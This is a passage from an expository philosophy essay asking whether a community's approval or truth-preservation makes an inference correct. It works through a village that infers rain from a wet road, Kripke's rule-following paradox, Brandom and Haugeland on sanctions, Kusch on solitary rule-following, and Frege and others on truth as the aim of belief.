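# Whether community approval or truth-preservation makes reasoning correct

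## What makes an inference correct, and what is in dispute

An inference is the act of coming to believe a conclusion on the basis of premises. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes, recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain wets the streets, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses shoes accordingly. People judge some inferences correct and others mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* opens by noting that people think it bad to hold inconsistent beliefs and criticise each other for missing the obvious consequences of what they believe. Philosophers disagree about where the standard for such criticism comes from. Some trace it to the community in which people reason, others to the aim of believing what is true.

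### Arguments and acts of inferring

"Reasoning" can mean either an argument or an inference, and the two are easily confused. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defines an argument as a set of propositions, some of them premises and at least one a conclusion, and an inference as a movement of thought. The argument about the wet streets doesn't depend on anyone believing it, but the inference occurs only when a particular person makes it at a particular time.

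An argument form is valid, or truth-preserving, when its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true. The argument about the streets has the form "if p then q; p; therefore q", which logicians call modus ponens. It is valid because no choice of p and q makes both premises true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises, as in "If the moon is cheese, mice live on it; the moon is cheese; therefore mice live on it". A counterexample shows that a form is invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, one can produce a counterexample either by finding another argument of the same form with plainly true premises and a plainly false conclusion, or by describing a circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

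If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter must be Greg's cousin. Many logicians still don't call this argument valid, because the conclusion follows from the meaning of the family words and not from the form of the sentences. Other reasonable arguments, which philosophers call inductive, make their conclusions likely without guaranteeing them. From "all swans observed so far have been white" and "Smoothy is a swan", one may reasonably conclude that Smoothy is white, though Smoothy may turn out to be black.

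On Boghossian's account, someone who infers makes the premises their reason for the conclusion, so others can ask whether the reason is good and hold the person responsible for reasoning well or badly. Digestion can also go well or badly, but people aren't responsible for how well they digest. For the same reason, he excludes the computations of the visual system and of machines. He also excludes mere association. For example, a gloomy man who thinks of the world's suffering whenever he notices that he is enjoying himself has not inferred one from the other.

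Boghossian adds that anyone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Smithies disputes this "taking condition" in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, arguing that we can understand inference without it. The condition goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, for whom inferring was judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Valaris explains in *What Reasoning Might Be* that Frege's wording needs loosening to cover false premises and premises that do not support the conclusion. Otherwise, a mistaken inference would not count as an inference, so it could not be an incorrect one.

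The validity of an argument does not determine which inference a person should draw. Suppose someone believes that it rained and that rain always wets the street, but then sees that the street is dry. The argument for "the street is wet" is still valid, but the sensible response is to give up one of its premises. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, concluded more generally that reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs and that modus ponens is not a rule about belief. Others have also adopted this distinction between logic and reasoning, and *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), a lecture given at Lund, builds on it.

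### A village that reasons from wet roads

Everyone in a certain village believes that if it rained, the road is wet. The belief is true. When the villagers get up and see a wet road they infer that it rained, and they praise those who draw this inference. Over 100 mornings the weather and the road look like this:

| | Road wet | Road dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| It did not rain | 30 | 50 | 80 |
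| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On the 30 wet mornings without rain something else wets the road, say heavy dew.

The villagers' inference has the form "if p then q; q; therefore p". Logicians call this affirming the consequent, and it is invalid. Each of the 30 dewy mornings is a counterexample, since both premises are true and the conclusion is false. An argument of the same form about a dog named Rex is also a counterexample: if Rex is a cat, Rex is an animal; Rex is an animal; therefore Rex is a cat. The villagers are right on 20 of the 50 wet mornings. Two other inferences have valid forms. Inferring "the road is wet" from "it rained" is right on all 20 rainy mornings, and inferring "it did not rain" from a dry road is right on all 50 dry mornings.

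The inference that the village praises, from a wet road to rain, does badly even if the villagers meant it as inductive reasoning and not as a guarantee. A wet road is some evidence of rain, because it raises the frequency of rain from 20 in 100 mornings to 20 in 50. But 20 in 50 is still less than half, so a villager who concluded from every wet road that it had not rained would be right more often, 30 times out of 50.

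### Norms, sanctions and ends

The villagers have a norm in the sense social scientists usually give the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), norms are a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and they typically appear as regular patterns of behaviour that social sanctions maintain. A sanction rewards or punishes what someone did, for example with praise or censure. The encyclopedia article *Norms* divides sanctions into material ones, such as bonuses and fines, and symbolic ones, such as expressions of approval. A compliment to the villager who says "it rained" is a symbolic sanction, and so is a raised eyebrow at the one who mentions dew.

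This definition favors the view that community approval makes an inference correct, because it already includes enforcement. A more neutral definition is that a norm of reasoning is a standard by which an inference counts as correct or incorrect, whatever people in fact do. The last clause distinguishes expecting that people should do something from expecting, statistically, that they will, a distinction the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also draws. Those who hold the community view can accept this clause. A village may censure an inference that most of its members draw when they are tired, and on the community view the censure, not how often people draw the inference, determines whether it is correct.

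Standards of correctness also differ from grounds for blame. Steinberger (2019), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, distinguishes directives, which guide people in what to believe, from evaluations, which classify acts and beliefs as correct or incorrect, and from appraisals, which are the basis for praising and blaming people. In his example, a man lends his bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and she dies in an accident soon afterwards. A utilitarian who judges acts by their actual consequences will call the loan wrong but not blame the man, who could not have foreseen the accident. Similarly, a child who grows up in the village and infers rain from a wet road may be blameless even if the inference is incorrect. The dispute is about evaluations, so an appeal to the community's praise has to mean praise of an inference as correct, rather than leniency towards the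 person who drew it.

The truth-preservation side needs the notion of a telos, the end or function of an activity, by which its performance can be judged good or bad. The function of a heart is to pump blood, so a heart that pumps feebly is a poor one whatever its owner thinks of it. Likewise, if truth is the telos of reasoning, then reasoning goes well or badly according to how it serves true belief. This standard applies whatever the reasoner's motive, even to a villager who infers rain simply to please the neighbours. But truth may not be the telos of reasoning. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that people produce reasons mostly to justify themselves and to persuade others. Kalis (2022), in *Normativity in social accounts of reasoning*, answers that persuading a critical audience takes at least some concern with getting things right, so reasoning can be a social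 tool and still aim at correctness.

### What it means to fix a norm

In the claim "the community fixes the norms of reasoning", the word "fixes" has at least four meanings, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between them.

Fixing a norm can mean making it the norm. A parliament fixes a speed limit in this sense, because its vote makes 50 the legal limit and a different vote would have made it 60. If the village fixes its norms of reasoning in the same sense, its approval is what makes it correct there to infer rain from a wet road.

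A community may also "fix" a norm in the sense of teaching it. Village children learn the inference from their elders, probably without lessons, because children learn much of what they know about local norms without deliberate instruction. But teaching a standard does not create it, just as a teacher who drills a class in the times tables does not determine what seven times eight is.

Enforcing a norm is different from setting it. Communities enforce norms by correcting, criticising and gossiping about people, and in bad cases by shunning them or worse. The police enforce speed limits they did not set, and an official can, out of ignorance or spite, enforce a regulation after its authors have repealed it.

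Finally, approval may fix a norm in the sense of being evidence of it, as a stopped watch fixes the time of an accident. A traveller who knows nothing about the local roads has some reason to think the inference to rain is good if everyone endorses it, but would lose that reason on seeing the table of mornings. Among people who check their conclusions, though, agreement can be very good evidence, and most of us rely on it for most of mathematics.

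The rival accounts disagree only about what makes an inference correct. Someone who thinks it is truth-preservation can accept everything psychologists have found about how children pick up norms and how groups punish deviation, and can add that the approval of competent people is often the best available evidence that an inference is correct. These findings therefore support the community's authority much less than they may first appear to.

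On the approval account, a community's praise and censure determine which inferences are correct. Inferring rain from a wet road is then correct in the village because the villagers approve of it.

On the truth account, an inference is correct when it serves the aim of truth, above all by preserving it. The villagers' inference is then incorrect, because on 30 of 50 wet mornings it leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

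A third view, the coordination account, combines elements of both. It holds that communities enforce norms of reasoning, and that the purpose of enforcing them is for members to share true beliefs.

The first two accounts give different verdicts when conditions in the village change. If the weather stays the same but the villagers start to censure anyone who infers rain from a wet road, the inference becomes incorrect on the approval account. On the truth account, it was incorrect all along and the villagers have only now noticed. If the villagers then go back to praising the inference, and there is no more dew, the road is wet on the 20 rainy mornings and on no others. The inference is correct again on the approval account. On the truth account, its status has to be reconsidered, since it is now right 20 times out of 20. Its form is still invalid, because nothing in it rules out a burst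 pipe wetting the road tomorrow. A truth account therefore needs some explanation of how to grade an inference that is reliable but not valid, and the words "above all" leave room for one.

The same question arises for language models. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a high rating might make the reasoning in an answer correct or might only reward it.

### Naturalism on both sides

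An account of norms is naturalist if it explains them by facts that science could study. Usage of the term varies widely, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* treats naturalism about knowledge as more a movement than a thesis. *Naturalism and Rationality* describes a minimal version, which requires only that a theory of human reason be consistent with our being material objects whose capacities natural selection produced. Hardly anyone in this dispute would reject the minimal version, but people disagree about the stronger requirement that natural facts explain the norms themselves.

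The approval account seems to meet the demand easily, since an anthropologist could record who praises whom and for what. The truth account may seem to require a standard beyond nature that no anthropologist could record, which can make the approval account look preferable.

A truth account can be naturalist too. In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau defends one that treats truth as a descriptive property, no more normative than a car's speed. If you want your car to go fast, you ought to tune it well. Similarly, if you want true beliefs, or have a moral reason to seek them, you ought to judge in ways that lead to them. The "ought" comes from the desire or the moral reason, while which ways of judging lead to truth is a matter of fact. Papineau acknowledges that his argument depends on a naturalist theory of content, which would explain in non-normative terms what makes a belief a belief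 about rain, for example, and when it is true. Several such theories exist, but all are disputed.

In her published reply to Papineau, Julia Tanney argued that nobody can explain normative phenomena in non-normative terms. If she is right, Papineau's project fails, and so does any approval account that tries to derive correctness from an anthropologist's record of praise and censure, since that record is also in non-normative terms. Wanting to be a naturalist is therefore no reason to prefer an approval account to one based on truth.

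## The case for community approval

Naturalism does not favor the approval account, so the account's defenders need another argument. They usually begin with creatures that do not yet reason, rather than with a case like the village, where the villagers seem simply mistaken. They ask how anything these creatures do could come to be correct or incorrect. If only the creatures' responses to one another could make it so, then those responses plausibly also determine what is correct once the creatures start to reason.

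### Imitation and censure

In *Heidegger on Being a Person*, Haugeland (1982) built a model of this kind while interpreting Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*. He imagined a community of creatures who are conformists by nature: they copy their neighbours and press them to do the same as everyone else. They must be able to perceive things and to change one another's habits more or less permanently, for instance by punishment, but they don't need thought, language or reasoning.

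In Haugeland's account, pressure to conform pulls the creatures' dispositions into clusters, and few creatures act in the ways that lie between. He compares this to how sociable range animals gather in herds with empty ground between them, though chance and other factors decide how many herds form and where. The young pick up their elders' dispositions, so a cluster can last for many generations.

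Haugeland calls these clusters norms because censure keeps them in place. A creature that is out of step does something its neighbours won't accept, not just something unusual. He contrasts norms with the philosopher David Lewis's conventions, which persist because each person finds it rational to do what the others already do. Haugeland's conformists make no such calculation, and their norms needn't benefit anyone.

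The creatures come to share dispositions to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, so their norms have an "if-then" structure. Haugeland illustrates this with chess. If nobody had ever written down the rules, players would still censure anyone who moved the king two squares. To do that, they would have to tell the king from the other pieces and a move from an accidental nudge. The same king would also figure in many norms, such as those about check and castling. Similarly, he says that someone who scratches graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, however well it scratches. An ape that reaches for bananas with a stick may fail to get them, but it can't misuse the stick, because no ape community has settled what sticks are for.

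Inference fits this model well. Suppose the creatures have acquired language, and they censure anyone who accepts "if it rained, the road is wet" and "it rained" but rejects "the road is wet". They then have a norm of inference, even though none of them has a word for "valid". Haugeland's norms, however, don't depend on success. That seems right for screwdrivers, but success in inference would presumably mean ending up with true beliefs, and the model gives no reason to think worse of a community that censures people for *not* inferring rain from a wet road. Haugeland later denied that social norms could explain everything in Heidegger's account of the self, according to the review of *Dasein Disclosed* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

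### The hut, the leaf and social rules

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom took up the idea that sanctions come before stated rules. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes his larger aim as basing the theory of meaning on social practice instead of representation. Brandom imagines a community without language whose members beat with sticks anyone who tries to enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain kind of tree. By beating intruders, the members treat entering without a leaf as incorrect and make the leaf a licence to enter, even though nobody has ever stated a rule about the hut.

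Brandom thinks people can treat an act as correct or incorrect before they can say that it is. He thinks some norms have to exist in practice first, because people would otherwise need a second rule to apply the first, a third to apply the second, and so on. On this view, a community first treats certain inferences as mistakes, and its logicians later put into words what its members were already doing.

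The legal theorist H. L. A. Hart gave a fuller description of social rules among people who can talk, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert later amended it. Kusch (2002), in *Normativity and Community*, quotes and accepts her version. A group has a social rule to do A in circumstances C if every member regularly does A in C, takes this pattern as a standard for criticising members, and regards a lapse as a fault. Members also criticise those who lapse, put pressure on those who seem about to, use words such as "ought" and "wrong", and feel bound to conform. Finally, each believes that every member has a claim on every other to do A, and is therefore entitled to pressure those who don't.

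This last condition separates a rule from bullying. A villager who scolds a neighbour for doubting that it rained thinks he is entitled to do so, and that the neighbour could rightly scold him if their positions were reversed. Haugeland's creatures pressure one another but don't think they are entitled to. The definition is too strict in one respect. Its conditions must hold for every member, so the village would not have the rule if a single easygoing villager never criticised anyone.

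Kusch also distinguishes following a rule from acting in accordance with it. Londoners on the Underground's escalators know they should stand on the right. Many tourists who can't read the signs stand on the right too, but they aren't following the rule, because following a rule requires knowing, at some level, both what you are doing and what you should be doing. Similarly, a parrot that squawks "wet" whenever it hears "rain" acts in accordance with a rule but doesn't follow it.

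### Plus and quus

The argument so far shows that a community can produce norms, but it leaves open whether an individual can too. Most defenders turn to Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) to argue that an individual can't.

Kripke asks you to suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", where x quus y is x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125 the right answer.

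If you say that you learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of stones together and counting the result, the sceptic can ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean "quount". Quounting agrees with counting on all the heaps you have met so far, but gives 5 for heaps that combine larger ones. Any further instruction consists of more words or images, which the sceptic can also reinterpret.

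A more promising reply is that even before anyone asked, you were disposed to answer 125 and not 5. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers numbers too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determine which function a person means, then someone who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing some other function rather than making mistakes in addition.

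These objections rest on a general demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) says that whatever fact gives a term its meaning must imply how the speaker ought to apply the term. A disposition implies only what she will do. Some philosophers reject the demand, holding that to call an application of "green" correct is only to class it with the true ones, and that no "ought" follows. If they are right, Kripke can't dismiss dispositions simply because they are not normative. His point about mistakes still holds, though, because the answer with the forgotten carry must still be classed as false.

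The paradox applies to inference in the same way. The villagers have inferred "the road is wet" from "it rained" on a finite number of mornings. Those inferences fit both modus ponens and a rule that agrees with modus ponens until next Tuesday and then permits the opposite conclusion. Nothing in the villagers' past behaviour rules out the second rule.

In his solution, which he presents as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about the individual and examines when people say that someone means plus. A teacher says that a child has learned to add once the child's answers match the teacher's often enough and the child's mistakes are not too bizarre. The teacher corrects a child who answers "5" to 68 + 57, and stops saying that the child adds if such answers continue. This practice works because people trained in the same way almost always agree. On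 this view, nothing deeper explains the agreement, such as a hidden grasp of plus that each person has separately.

Kripke's solution supports the approval account less than people often suppose. His claim is about when members of a community may say that someone follows a rule. He warned against reading it as a definition on which the sum of two numbers is whatever nearly everyone would answer, and it leaves the community free to say that 68 + 57 would be 125 whatever anyone thought. A defender of the approval account has to add the premise, which Kripke doesn't supply, that the community's agreement makes the answer correct.

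### How much company a rule needs

Philosophers who think that rules depend on a community disagree about how much community is needed. Kusch, who builds on earlier work by Colin McGinn, arranges the possible positions on a scale:

| Thesis | Condition for an individual to follow a rule |
|---|---|
| Strongest present-tense | The individual now takes part in a group whose other members follow the very same rule |
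| Strong present-tense | The individual now takes part in a group whose other members follow some rule or other |
| Past-tense | The individual has at some time taken part in a group whose other members followed that rule or another |
| Moderate | Members of an existing group judge parts of the individual's behaviour to be like their own when they follow the very same rule |
| Weak | One can imagine a community whose members follow the rule |
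| Weakest | Members of an existing group judge aspects of the individual's behaviour to be like aspects of their own when they follow some rule or other |

The first three conditions are necessary, while the others are meant to be both necessary and sufficient. Kusch and David Bloor defend the strongest thesis. The past-tense thesis, held by Norman Malcolm and Meredith Williams, is the most common among those who side with the community. Kusch assigns the moderate thesis to Kripke and the weak one to Christopher Peacocke. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker hold the weakest, which Kusch counts as individualism.

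Kusch rejects the weak thesis because we can imagine a community for nearly any rule, so the condition excludes almost nothing. Under the moderate thesis, a castaway who has never met anyone would count as following our rules if he passed our tests. Kusch replies that our main test is whether people can explain themselves in conversation, which this castaway can't do with us.

To argue for the strongest thesis, he imagines that he and his wife adopt a rule to go running in the morning, without having thought about illness, visiting relatives or hangovers. When such mornings come up, they decide whether the rule still applies, and each decision adds to its content. If he ran alone, with nobody to answer to, whatever he decided about a hangover would fix what the rule required, so he could never get it wrong. What seems right to him can differ from what is right only when someone else can object.

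Individualists try to show that this gap can exist for someone living without other people. McGinn argues that the first person to follow any rule must have followed it alone. Kusch replies that the inventor of rugby could not have followed its rules without other players. His example refutes the general claim about first followers, but inferring that the road is wet, unlike playing rugby, doesn't require other participants. Simon Blackburn suggests that a person's past and future selves could check each other as neighbours do. Kusch has the stronger argument here, because neighbours can keep disagreeing, whereas a past self can't reply and the present self always decides.

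Baker and Hacker imagine Robinson Crusoe decorating his walls with a repeated pattern of a dash and three dots. He notices a group of four dots, looks annoyed, checks his model and rubs one dot out. He seems to have corrected a mistake. Williams replies that his annoyance might be rebellion against the pattern, and that he might be starting a new pattern when he rubs out the dot. She thinks nothing in his solitary life distinguishes correcting an error from changing the rule.

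Grant Gillett gives the example of a castaway, "Robinson junior", who has grown up alone and learns of his mistakes from the world. He marks his pots of dried fruit with red dye. One day a change in his brain stops him from seeing red properly, so he concludes that the dried fruit is finished, and later finds that it isn't. When he bleeds an animal, he can discover that his colour vision has changed. Kusch objects that disappointment doesn't amount to a concept of correctness, and that someone who can infer a fault in his own vision from the colour of blood must already have that concept.

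Kusch may well be right about how people acquire the concept. But the castaway's conclusion about the fruit was false before he or anyone else assessed it. The same is true in Kusch's example of a solitary player with a Rubik's cube, who sees three faces of one colour each, thinks he has solved it, then turns it round and finds a mixed face. Kusch says that the player must still decide what counts as a solution, for instance whether there is a limit on moves or whether he may consult a book. Those decisions leave room for dispute, but once the player has settled on one colour per face, he only has to turn the cube to see his mistake. These examples suggest that people may need a community to learn what a mistake is, but that the community doesn't decide which conclusions are mistaken. Whether a whole community can be wrong together is a harder question, which Kusch's critics also raise.

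### Goodman on accepted practice

Nelson Goodman applied a similar idea to logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). People justify a particular deductive inference by showing that it follows a valid rule. Goodman argued that the rule is justified in turn by its "conformity with accepted deductive practice", meaning its agreement with the particular inferences we draw and sanction. He granted that this looks circular, since rules and inferences justify each other, but he thought the circle a virtuous one. When a rule yields an inference we refuse to accept, we amend the rule, and when an inference breaks a rule we refuse to amend, we reject the inference. Repeated adjustment brings rules and inferences into agreement, and Goodman thought that no further justification was available or needed.

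Goodman's proposal makes the approval account much harder to refute with a case like the village. The villagers praise the inference from a wet road to rain, but presumably they would refuse to infer that Rex the dog is a cat, though that inference has the same form. They can't accept the form as a deductive rule while refusing its result for Rex. If they say that the inference to rain was inductive all along, they have to reconcile it with what else they accept about evidence, including what they would say after counting the 30 dewy mornings. On this version, a community's authority belongs to its whole practice after adjustment, so the rest of what the villagers accept can override their praise for one inference.

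The example also raises a question for Goodman, because the villagers refuse to infer that Rex is a cat when they can see that he is a dog. If they reject inferences that lead from truths to plain falsehoods, truth-preservation seems to be guiding their adjustments. A defender of Goodman can answer that rejecting such inferences is part of accepted practice, perhaps its most settled part. The two sides would then agree about nearly every inference and disagree only about a community whose settled practice allowed such inferences. Goodman's procedure would give that community no reason to change.

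### Recent naturalist versions

Jaroslav Peregrin, a philosopher of logic who builds on Brandom, offers an evolutionary version in *Normative Species* (2023). He argues that humans evolved a tendency to take up normative attitudes, which means treating what others do as right or wrong. Rules, including the rules of inference, exist when the attitudes of many people come to agree and support each other. An observer can describe these attitudes in the terms of natural science, but a member who calls an inference correct is taking a side within the practice rather than reporting on the attitudes.

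This distinction between observing and taking part lets Peregrin keep his naturalism without translating "correct" as "approved of here". He also thinks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a speaker may apply a word wherever it is correct to do so, but need not. On a parallel view of inference, people would not have to draw every conclusion their community would accept.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed recent account in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They model a person as someone who acts by completing patterns from memory. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Saying "hello" is a convention for someone if they would switch to "duck duck duck" after having their memories edited so that people had always greeted each other that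 way. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, provided that the pattern holds throughout a society, among strangers as well as friends. Handwashing on coming home is therefore not normative if only one family enforces it.

They also define what it takes to be sensitive to sanctions. Write p(a | o, m) for the probability that a person with memory m does a on observing o. Now change the memory to m′ by adding disapproval to at least one remembered case of someone doing a. In slightly simplified notation, the person is sensitive to that disapproval if

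p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m).

The person who did *a* in the remembered case can be anyone. In this way, sanctions differ from reinforcement, which works on the creature that receives it. Someone can learn a norm from gossip about a stranger, even if the stranger never hears it. Convention also determines which words and gestures count as disapproval.

This explains how norms persist better than Haugeland's model, in which creatures had to work on their neighbours directly, but it is less clear how much it supports the approval account. Leibo and colleagues mention skilful woodworking, which other people encourage but which woodworkers also reproduce for physical reasons, such as the stability of what they make. Modus ponens may be similar. People praise it, but they would probably still use it without praise because it doesn't lead them from true beliefs to false ones. The praise would make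 it a norm on the 2024 definition, but people would be enforcing a standard that their praise didn't create.

### Brandom's objections to reinforcement

Brandom discusses Haugeland's model in *Making It Explicit* and thinks it is incomplete. He raises two objections to a version that appeals to naturalists because nothing in it is normative. On this version, to sanction someone is just to reinforce behaviour, that is, to make it more or less likely.

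One problem is that sanctions fit many rules, just as past sums do. The people around the hut have beaten a finite number of intruders. Their beatings fit the rule "no entry without an oak leaf", but they fit equally well a rule that demands oak until the first snow and birch afterwards. Including what the people are disposed to do in future doesn't help, for the reasons Kripke gave about addition. Brandom calls this the problem of gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit a party, because a theorist can draw the boundary of a rule almost anywhere and still include every recorded case.

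Haugeland could reply that norms depend on each other. Someone who wants to alter the rule about how the king moves must also alter the rules about check and castling to match. This makes strange rules harder to construct, but a sceptic can alter the whole set at once. Leibo and colleagues rely on similarity between situations, so that disapproval in one case carries over to others like it. The sceptic will ask why the first snowy morning counts as similar to the mornings before it. Replying that people's brains will treat it as similar only describes what people will do, which the sceptic never doubted.

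The better reply is to accept the point. Kusch already holds that people give a rule its content by applying it, and he can say that nothing settled the case of snow until snow fell and people reacted. This seems harmless for a rule about a hut. It is much harder to accept for reasoning, because an inference that nobody has yet assessed would be neither correct nor incorrect, and the first person to work out a long sum would have no right answer to find.

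Brandom's other objection is that a sanction can be undeserved. Suppose a woman shows the required oak leaf at the hut, but a short-sighted guard takes it for birch and beats her. If acting incorrectly is just doing what gets one beaten, she acted incorrectly, yet plainly the guard made the mistake. Likewise, a villager may get praise for a muddled inference because he is rich or because his audience wasn't listening.

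Defenders can say that a norm is a general pattern of sanctioning and that the guard's blow is not part of it. Both Haugeland's clusters and the society-wide patterns of Leibo and colleagues allow for this. Defenders might add that the others will punish the guard. These replies deal with an isolated blunder, but they work less well for a bias that most of the guards share, because the undeserved beatings are then part of the pattern and those who should punish the guards have the same bias. Each further layer of punishment, like the first, is open to gerrymandering.

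Brandom himself responds by dropping the restriction to reinforcement. On his view, what matters is which sanctions an act deserves, whether or not anyone delivers them. Some sanctions change what a person may do. Someone who enters the hut without a leaf might lose the right to attend the weekly festival, and nobody can explain that penalty without speaking of rights. People can also respond to the penalty correctly or incorrectly, so explanation in terms of norms never reaches a level at which there is only behaviour.

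Critics doubt that this is an explanation. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls Brandom's chapter on norms one of the most unsatisfactory sections of his book. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that he fails by his own standards, since he set out to avoid both the regress of rules and the reduction of norms to regular behaviour. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, defends him with a corrected account of sanctions and an expressivist reading. Expressivism in Brandom's sense is the view that words such as "correct" make explicit what people already do when they treat something as correct. If so, Brandom does not need to define correctness in terms of behaviour, because such words were never meant to provide that definition.

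Salis's defence may save Brandom from the charge of failed reduction, but it weakens the support his view gives the approval account. On this defence, an inference is correct if it deserves approval, whether or not the community approves of it. Someone who holds the truth account can accept this and add that inferences deserve approval when they preserve truth.

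## The case for truth as the aim of reasoning

Anyone who says that inferences deserve approval when they preserve truth has to explain why preserving truth matters. Suppose a visitor tells the villagers that they are wrong on 30 of their 50 wet mornings, and one replies that nobody there minds. The visitor needs a reason why the mistakes still count against the inference. Gottlob Frege described how truth could set a standard for thinking but said little about why thinkers should aim at truth. Later writers have given several answers.

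### Frege on the laws of truth

In the preface to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege warned that the word "law" is ambiguous. Some laws state what is the case, as the laws of physics do, and others prescribe what people should do. Frege thought the laws of logic state what is the case. One of them is that everything is identical with itself, which is not specifically about thinking. But he added that any law of this kind also yields a prescription, because people ought to think in accordance with it. If it is a law of physics that nothing travels faster than light, people ought not to believe that some particle did. The laws of logic are more general than those of physics, since they apply to thinking about any subject.

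By a law of logic, a proposition and its negation are never both true. So if the aim is to believe only what is true, anyone who believes both "it rained" and "it did not rain" has missed it at least once, and she can know this without checking whether it rained. Similarly, someone who starts from true premises and reasons by modus ponens can't arrive at a falsehood. Harman's distinction between logic and revising beliefs suggests that it is harder to say exactly what a reasoner should do in light of these facts.

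Frege argued against psychologism, the view that logic describes how people actually think. If it did, a change in human minds could make a valid inference invalid. He imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. Psychologism implies that their laws hold for them and ours for us, but Frege said that such beings would show a previously unknown kind of madness. His objection also applies to the approval account if we replace minds with communities, because two villages with opposite practices would each be reasoning correctly by the account's standard. Some defenders of the approval account will accept that consequence, so answering them requires an argument beyond the charge of madness.

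What logic prescribes depends on its aim. In an 1897 fragment included in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege wrote that the word "true" can indicate the goal of logic, as "good" can for ethics and "beautiful" for aesthetics. Evnine, in *Frege on Truth, Beauty and Goodness*, finds four separate points in Frege's comparisons of this kind, including that logic guides people towards truth much as ethics guides them towards the good.

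Frege didn't try to justify truth as the aim of reasoning from outside logic. He thought that within logic, we can justify a law only by deriving it from other laws, so we can't justify the most basic ones. He mentioned the idea that our nature and circumstances force us to make judgements, and that we can't go on judging if we discard the law of identity, but he neither endorsed nor disputed it.

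### Belief and its aim

Perhaps reasoning aims at truth because belief does. If someone offered you a thousand pounds to believe that it rained last night, you could pretend to believe it or imagine the rain in detail. But you couldn't come to believe it just for the money, because you know the money has no bearing on whether it rained. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that this limit follows from what belief is. If you could knowingly take up a state of mind at will, whether or not its content was true, it would not be a belief. He summed this up by saying that beliefs aim at truth.

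In "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), David Velleman tried to explain what it means for belief to aim at truth. He pointed out that believing a proposition involves treating it as true, but so does imagining it or assuming it for the sake of argument. Unlike a novelist who imagines that her heroine lives in Leeds, someone who believes a proposition aims to treat it as true only if it is true. This aim needn't be conscious; it is enough that the person's mind regulates her beliefs in ways that tend to keep the true ones and drop the false ones.

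Ralph Wedgwood treats the claim that belief aims at truth as a metaphor for the norm that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. Nobody can follow this norm directly, because a person who could simply pick out the truths would not need to reason. People therefore have to follow other rules, such as those of logic, and Wedgwood holds that these rules have authority because of their connection to correct belief.

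Nishi Shah argued in "How Truth Governs Belief" (2003) that the concept of belief includes the standard of truth, so anyone who asks what to believe has already accepted that standard. This would explain why, when you ask yourself whether to believe that it rained, the question immediately gives way to whether it rained. Shah argued that a mere tendency of beliefs to track the truth can't explain this. Wishful thinking also produces beliefs, and does so with little regard for truth, yet nobody who is openly deciding what to believe can count a wish as a reason.

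These proposals would give the visitor an answer. Inference produces beliefs, and if there was only dew, the villager's belief that it rained is incorrect, whatever his neighbours think. That standard applies to him because he has a belief. A way of inferring that often leads from true beliefs to false ones is therefore a bad way of forming beliefs. The same standard would apply to a castaway, provided that he could have beliefs without a community, which some of Kripke's followers would deny.

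Gabor (2024), in *Deontic Intentionality*, defends a more demanding form of the norm, on which one ought to believe p if and only if p. This seems to require people to believe every truth, including useless and distressing ones and those for which they have no evidence. Gabor replies that these cases show only that the easiest way to come to believe the truth is a bad one. If you ought to be at your sister's wedding and the easiest way to get there is to take a neighbour's car without asking, you ought not to take the car, but you still ought to be at the wedding. Likewise, you ought not to guess at a truth for which you have no evidence, though it may still be true that you ought to believe it.

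This reply is persuasive where a better route to the truth exists, but less so for a truth that nobody could ever discover. Gabor answers that people, unlike other animals, live by joining in a potentially endless variety of projects, so we can't draw a fixed boundary around the truths they could find or use. The weaker norm, on which false beliefs are incorrect but nobody has to believe every truth, is enough for the truth account.

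A sceptic might accept all this as a point about the word "belief", but still ask why anyone should have beliefs rather than some looser mental state, judged by how comforting it is as well as by whether it is true. Knowing why some creatures have beliefs at all helps to answer this question.

### Biological function

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. On this view, a thing can have a function that it usually fails to perform. Most sperm never reach an egg, but reaching one is still their function, because the few that succeeded explain why sperm exist now.

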